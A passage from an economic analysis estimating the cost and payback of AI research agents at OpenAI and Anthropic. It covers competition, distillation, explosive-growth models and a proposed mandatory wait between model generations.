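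The same split would put $30 billion of OpenAI's $50 billion compute budget for 2026 into research. Agents would then account for about 8% of research compute. The true share could easily be higher, because the heaviest users spend almost ten times as much as the median researcher. If the average is twice the median, the share is 16%. These estimates use list prices, and if those include a 60% margin, the cost to OpenAI falls from 8% to about 3% of its research compute budget.

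We can also use these shares to check whether acceleration sustains itself, as Cunningham and colleagues wanted to do. By their method, a share of 8% means that one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes research only about 1–2% more productive. Even a share of 16% gives less than 5%, far below the 15% they require for self-sustaining acceleration. OpenAI might be spending far less on agents than it should, in which case these figures are too low, but they still make it harder to believe that the loop already sustains itself.

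### Payback times with these figures

The break-even formula gives the payback time as F / ((s − 1)V − c), where F is the training cost charged to research, s is the speed-up, V is the value of a year's progress at the old pace, and c is the yearly cost of running the agents. The estimate above gives c = $2.3 billion.

If each dollar of research produces 40 cents of gross profit, as it did with GPT-5, then V, the value of a year's progress, is $12 billion on $30 billion of research compute.

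F depends on how much of the cost counts. Four months of research compute, roughly one generation of models, costs $10 billion. If final training runs still take about a tenth of research compute, as they did at OpenAI in 2024, they cost $1 billion of that. OpenAI could also split the cost of the final runs between research and customers in proportion to the running compute each uses. Research agents would use $2.3 billion of running compute a year and customers $20 billion, so research's share would be about a tenth, or $0.1 billion.

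| Speed-up | F = $0.1 billion (research's share of the final runs) | F = $1 billion (all final runs) | F = $10 billion (all research compute) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 4 weeks | 9 months | nearly 8 years |
| 1.7 | 6 days | 2 months | 20 months |
| 2 | 4 days | 5 weeks | 12 months |
| 3 | 2 days | 17 days | 5.5 months |

The agents don't even cover their running cost if the speed-up is below about 1.19. The second row is close to METR's estimate of what AI has added at Anthropic. OpenAI's speed-up may be different.

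The right-hand column overstates the cost of automation, because OpenAI would have done most of this research for its products anyway. The left-hand column is closer to how developers work today, because they train models to sell, and also using them for research adds little beyond the cost of running them. On these assumptions, research agents probably already pay for themselves.

The answer changes if a developer has to recover the cost before it releases its next model. For a model that stays in use for four months, as GPT-5 did, a speed-up of about 1.4 is enough to cover the cost of the final runs, but covering all the research compute would take about 3.7.

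V, the value of a year's progress, matters even more than F. Anthropic's estimated gross profit of $13 billion a quarter would put V at $52 billion. With the other figures unchanged, a speed-up of 1.7 would then repay the full $10 billion in three and a half months instead of 20.

This way of estimating V attributes all gross profit to recent progress. That is partly right because, as Epoch AI points out, the leading developers' small lead makes it hard for them to keep a market advantage if their capability stays fixed. But customers also stay because of habit or because switching is expensive. In *Anthropic*, an analysis for investors, Rolfes (2026) puts the half-life of benchmark leads at six to 12 months and says switching costs last longer. To the extent that customers would have stayed without the recent progress, this estimate of V is too high.

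### When every developer speeds up

Faster research also gives each model less time to earn money. GPT-5 made a gross profit of $0.5 billion a month for four months. Suppose customers pay only for the best model. If every developer worked twice as fast, a better model would arrive after two months, so each model would make $1 billion instead of $2 billion. OpenAI would release twice as many models and make the same gross profit as before, but it would also have to pay to run the agents. Only customers would gain, because they would get better models sooner at the same price.

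If customers pay for what a model can do, regardless of how it compares with competing models, all developers can profit from speeding up their research at the same time. This is because better models take on work that nobody would have paid AI to do before.

Anthropic's results support both views. Its revenue grew twelvefold in a year when OpenAI's and Google's models were also improving, so it can't have grown only by being ahead. But quarterly growth then fell from 144% to 47%. Mowshowitz attributes much of the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were less impressive relative to its rivals', as several of its releases were unpopular and OpenAI's Astra did well. Seasonal demand may also have contributed.

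To allow for competition, let k be the share of the value of faster progress that the developer keeps. Payback time becomes

F / (k(s − 1)V − c)

With V at $12 billion, F at $1 billion and a speed-up of 1.7, a developer that keeps all the gains recovers its money in two months. If it keeps half, payback takes a little over six months, because the agents still cost the same to run. If it keeps less than about 27%, it never recovers its money.

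Society can still have a large net gain in that case. A speed-up of 1.7 produces $8.4 billion of extra value a year in this example, and customers receive whatever part of it the developer doesn't keep. A full estimate of the social return must also subtract harms that don't appear in the developer's accounts, such as the risks of AI advancing faster than safety research.

Even when competition passes most of the gain on to customers, each company still has a reason to buy agents, because it loses existing customers if its rivals automate and it doesn't. The industry as a whole can therefore spend a great deal on agents without becoming more profitable.

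### Copying and distillation

Rivals can also get the results of automated research without paying for most of it. Denain and Wu note that a company that learns from the leaders what works can skip many of the experiments the leaders ran to find out. Since final training runs took only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, a rival that somehow knew everything OpenAI had learned could in principle have produced similar models for about a tenth of the cost.

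Real copying is less complete. Anthropic says MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to distill it. If copying saves on experiments, MiniMax should spend an unusually large share of its research compute on final runs. Its share is high, at 22.6%, but much of that went into Hailuo, its line of video models. Without Hailuo, the share could be as low as 12%, about the same as at Z.ai. Denain and Wu rightly put little weight on a comparison of three companies.

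How quickly others catch up is better documented. Stewart reports that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by about four months since January 2026, and the gap has widened slightly since October 2025. Customers satisfied with four-month-old capabilities can therefore switch to a cheaper model.

Nolan reports that price cuts on new models and contractual discounts reduced Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters. Over a year, that would be $2.4 billion, about as much as the estimated cost of OpenAI's research agents. Competitors' price cuts may be one reason, though Anthropic could also be passing on lower running costs.

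So far, copying seems to have cost the leaders less money than a four-month gap might suggest. According to Epoch AI, China's six leading AI companies earn about 10% as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do together. Many customers evidently pay extra for the newest models or for the products around them. Copying threatens the return on automated research more if rivals also copy the agents that do the research, because their own research then speeds up too.

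### How a lead can grow

A lead of the same length is worth more to the leader when progress is faster. Rivals who stay four months behind would, if everyone moved three times as fast, lack a year's worth of progress at today's pace, and customers should pay more to avoid that larger gap. The open-weight gap widened slightly during a period of faster progress, which fits this argument, although a few months of data can't establish it.

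The gap can also grow in calendar time if the leader speeds up more than its rivals. Suppose a company is four months ahead and speeds up by a factor of 1.7, while its rivals speed up by 1.4. After a year, its lead has grown by 3.6 months of progress at the old pace. Forethought's case for an intelligence explosion implies a much larger gap. If the first developer to fully automate its research could build dramatically better systems within months on the same chips, rivals might not catch up before it had earned back everything it spent.

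To protect such a lead, a developer may have to keep its best model to itself so that rivals can't distill it. Without customers, the model would have to pay for itself through research alone, which moves the developer towards the right-hand side of the table. At V = $12 billion and a speed-up of 1.7, research would have to cover the full $1 billion cost of the final runs instead of $0.1 billion. Payback would still take only two months, so the developer could afford secrecy if the research that led to the model also served other products.

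A developer also gives up computing time. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) reports that the industry isn't buying enough compute to meet demand, even though the largest cloud companies are expected to invest nearly $700 billion in 2026. If so, the developer could have sold each hour that a chip spends running a research agent. List prices are then a fair measure of what agents cost, and the $2.3 billion estimate shouldn't be reduced for the profit margin.

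The developer gives up this revenue only while the agents are working, but their discoveries can keep saving money afterwards. Suppose OpenAI uses $50 million of chip time on a search and could have sold that time for $75 million. The search makes serving customers 1% cheaper, which saves $200 million a year on an annual bill of $20 billion. OpenAI recovers the lost revenue in four and a half months. If the improvement works only for one model that lasts four months, OpenAI doesn't quite break even. If it carries over to later models, it is a very good investment.

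Chips should also become easier to get as new data centers open. Anthropic expects to replace its expensive short-term contracts with cheaper long-term capacity, but long-term contracts commit it to spending whether or not its research succeeds. Of the $895 billion it has promised to spend, $69.8 billion is due by the end of September 2027, according to MarketWatch. That is slightly more than a year of revenue at the third-quarter rate, so Anthropic has to keep growing to meet its obligations and pay its staff.

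### When higher output pays for more research

A developer can use its income to buy more chips, do more research with them and earn more income. Davidson and colleagues study this loop for a whole economy in a working paper for the National Bureau of Economic Research. Their model has several research sectors, and progress in one makes research in the others more productive. For instance, better chips help software researchers, and better software helps chip designers. The model combines this technological loop with an economic one, in which higher output finances further research.

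A simplified version shows how the two reinforce each other. Suppose an economy reinvests its output and increases its stock of machines and AI by 1%. If machines do a share a of ordinary production, output rises directly by a percent. If they also do a share f of research, research effort rises by f percent, and technology eventually improves by r × f percent. Each round of reinvestment is larger than the last if

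a + r × f > 1

If a = 0.4 and r = 0.8, software research alone would fade out, because r is below 1. Growth doesn't explode if machines do 30% of research, which makes the sum 0.64, but it does if they do 80%, which makes the sum 1.04. The economy can therefore have explosive growth even if a laboratory with a fixed number of chips could not.

According to World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, growth is explosive when every dollar the economy spends on running AI ultimately returns more than a dollar of output.

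In Davidson and colleagues' full model, growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. In their simulation of explosive growth within six years, AI takes over all software research but only 5% of the work in other sectors.

Forethought separately estimates that software alone has about a 50% chance of sustaining accelerating progress, compared with 65% for better chip technology alone and 80% for producing more chips. But chips take years to design and manufacture, so the loops that seem most likely to keep going are slower to repay a developer.

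The economists Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti object that the tasks left to people would weaken the effect. If production needs every task, the slowest ones limit output. If people do a share h of the work and get no faster, while AI does the rest infinitely fast, output can rise to at most 1/h times its old level. Automating 5% of the work then adds only about 5% to output, and automating 80% makes output five times as high.

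Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks don't prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. In the simple example, once AI does its part almost instantly, output doubles every year only if the share of work left to people halves every year, from 20% to 10% to 5%. AI might take over digital work that fast, but physical work and jobs that the law reserves for people would probably take longer. Jones and Tonetti's objection therefore seems stronger for the economy as a whole than for AI research, where a developer controls its own workplace and much of the work is already digital.

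Growth in the wider economy helps a developer only if the developer captures some of it. Chipmakers, electricity suppliers and customers all take a share. Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute spending was 40 cents in early 2025, about $2.10 in the second quarter of 2026, and $1.70 in the third. From the second quarter to the third, compute spending rose by about $4.3 billion and revenue by $5.4 billion, or about $1.25 of extra revenue per extra dollar of compute. This is not the full return on an extra dollar of research, because some of the compute went into models that hadn't earned anything yet, and other spending also helped to raise revenue.

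Anthropic's loop also does not yet run mainly on its own income. According to Parekh, its operations brought in $3.9 billion in cash in the first half of 2026, while financing brought in $110.8 billion. Investors are paying for growth in advance, so the loop can run faster than revenue alone would allow. If they lost confidence, research spending could fall long before anyone knew whether the loop was strong enough to pay for itself.

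### A required wait between generations

In November 2026, Amodei proposed requiring a much stronger model to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before helping to build the next one. How the wait would affect payback depends mainly on what the researchers do in the meantime.

Suppose the developer keeps using the previous model, which gives a speed-up of 1.7, when the new one would give 2. At V = $12 billion, the upgrade is worth $3.6 billion a year, so it would repay a $1 billion training cost in a little over three months. With the wait, payback comes five to six months after the model is finished. The delay costs the developer $0.6 billion to $0.9 billion in lost progress, but it doesn't shorten the model's working life, because its successor has to wait too. The developer can therefore still recover the training cost.

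The result is much worse if work on the next model can't start until the wait is over. A cycle of 127 days, the time GPT-5 spent as OpenAI's main model, would become 187 to 217 days, and a speed-up of 2 would fall to between 1.4 and 1.2. At 1.4, repaying $1 billion would take about six months instead of five weeks, and at 1.2 the agents would no longer cover their running cost. This is an extreme case, since people and older agents are unlikely to stop working during the wait, but rules that also restricted older models could bring the result closer to it.

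A fixed wait matters more as research speeds up. If automation cut the cycle to 30 days, a 60-day wait could triple its length. The rule would reduce developers' returns relatively little at today's pace, but would take away much of the return from an intelligence explosion. Amodei's proposal covers only much stronger models, so developers could still use a series of small improvements without waiting, unless regulators counted them together.

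A company that waited alone would also give its rivals time to catch up. Ninety days is most of the four-month lead over open-weight models, and about as long as GPT-5 stayed ahead of Gemini. Mowshowitz interprets Anthropic's filing to mean that the company won't slow down by itself and wants any such measures to apply across the industry.

If all developers had to wait and new models arrived less often, each model would have longer to earn money. With 60 to 90 more days at the same monthly profit, GPT-5 would have made $2.9 billion to $3.4 billion instead of $2 billion. That is still less than the $5 billion spent on research before it, but it would have reduced the $3 billion shortfall by $0.9 billion to $1.4 billion. Customers would have had to wait longer for a better model.
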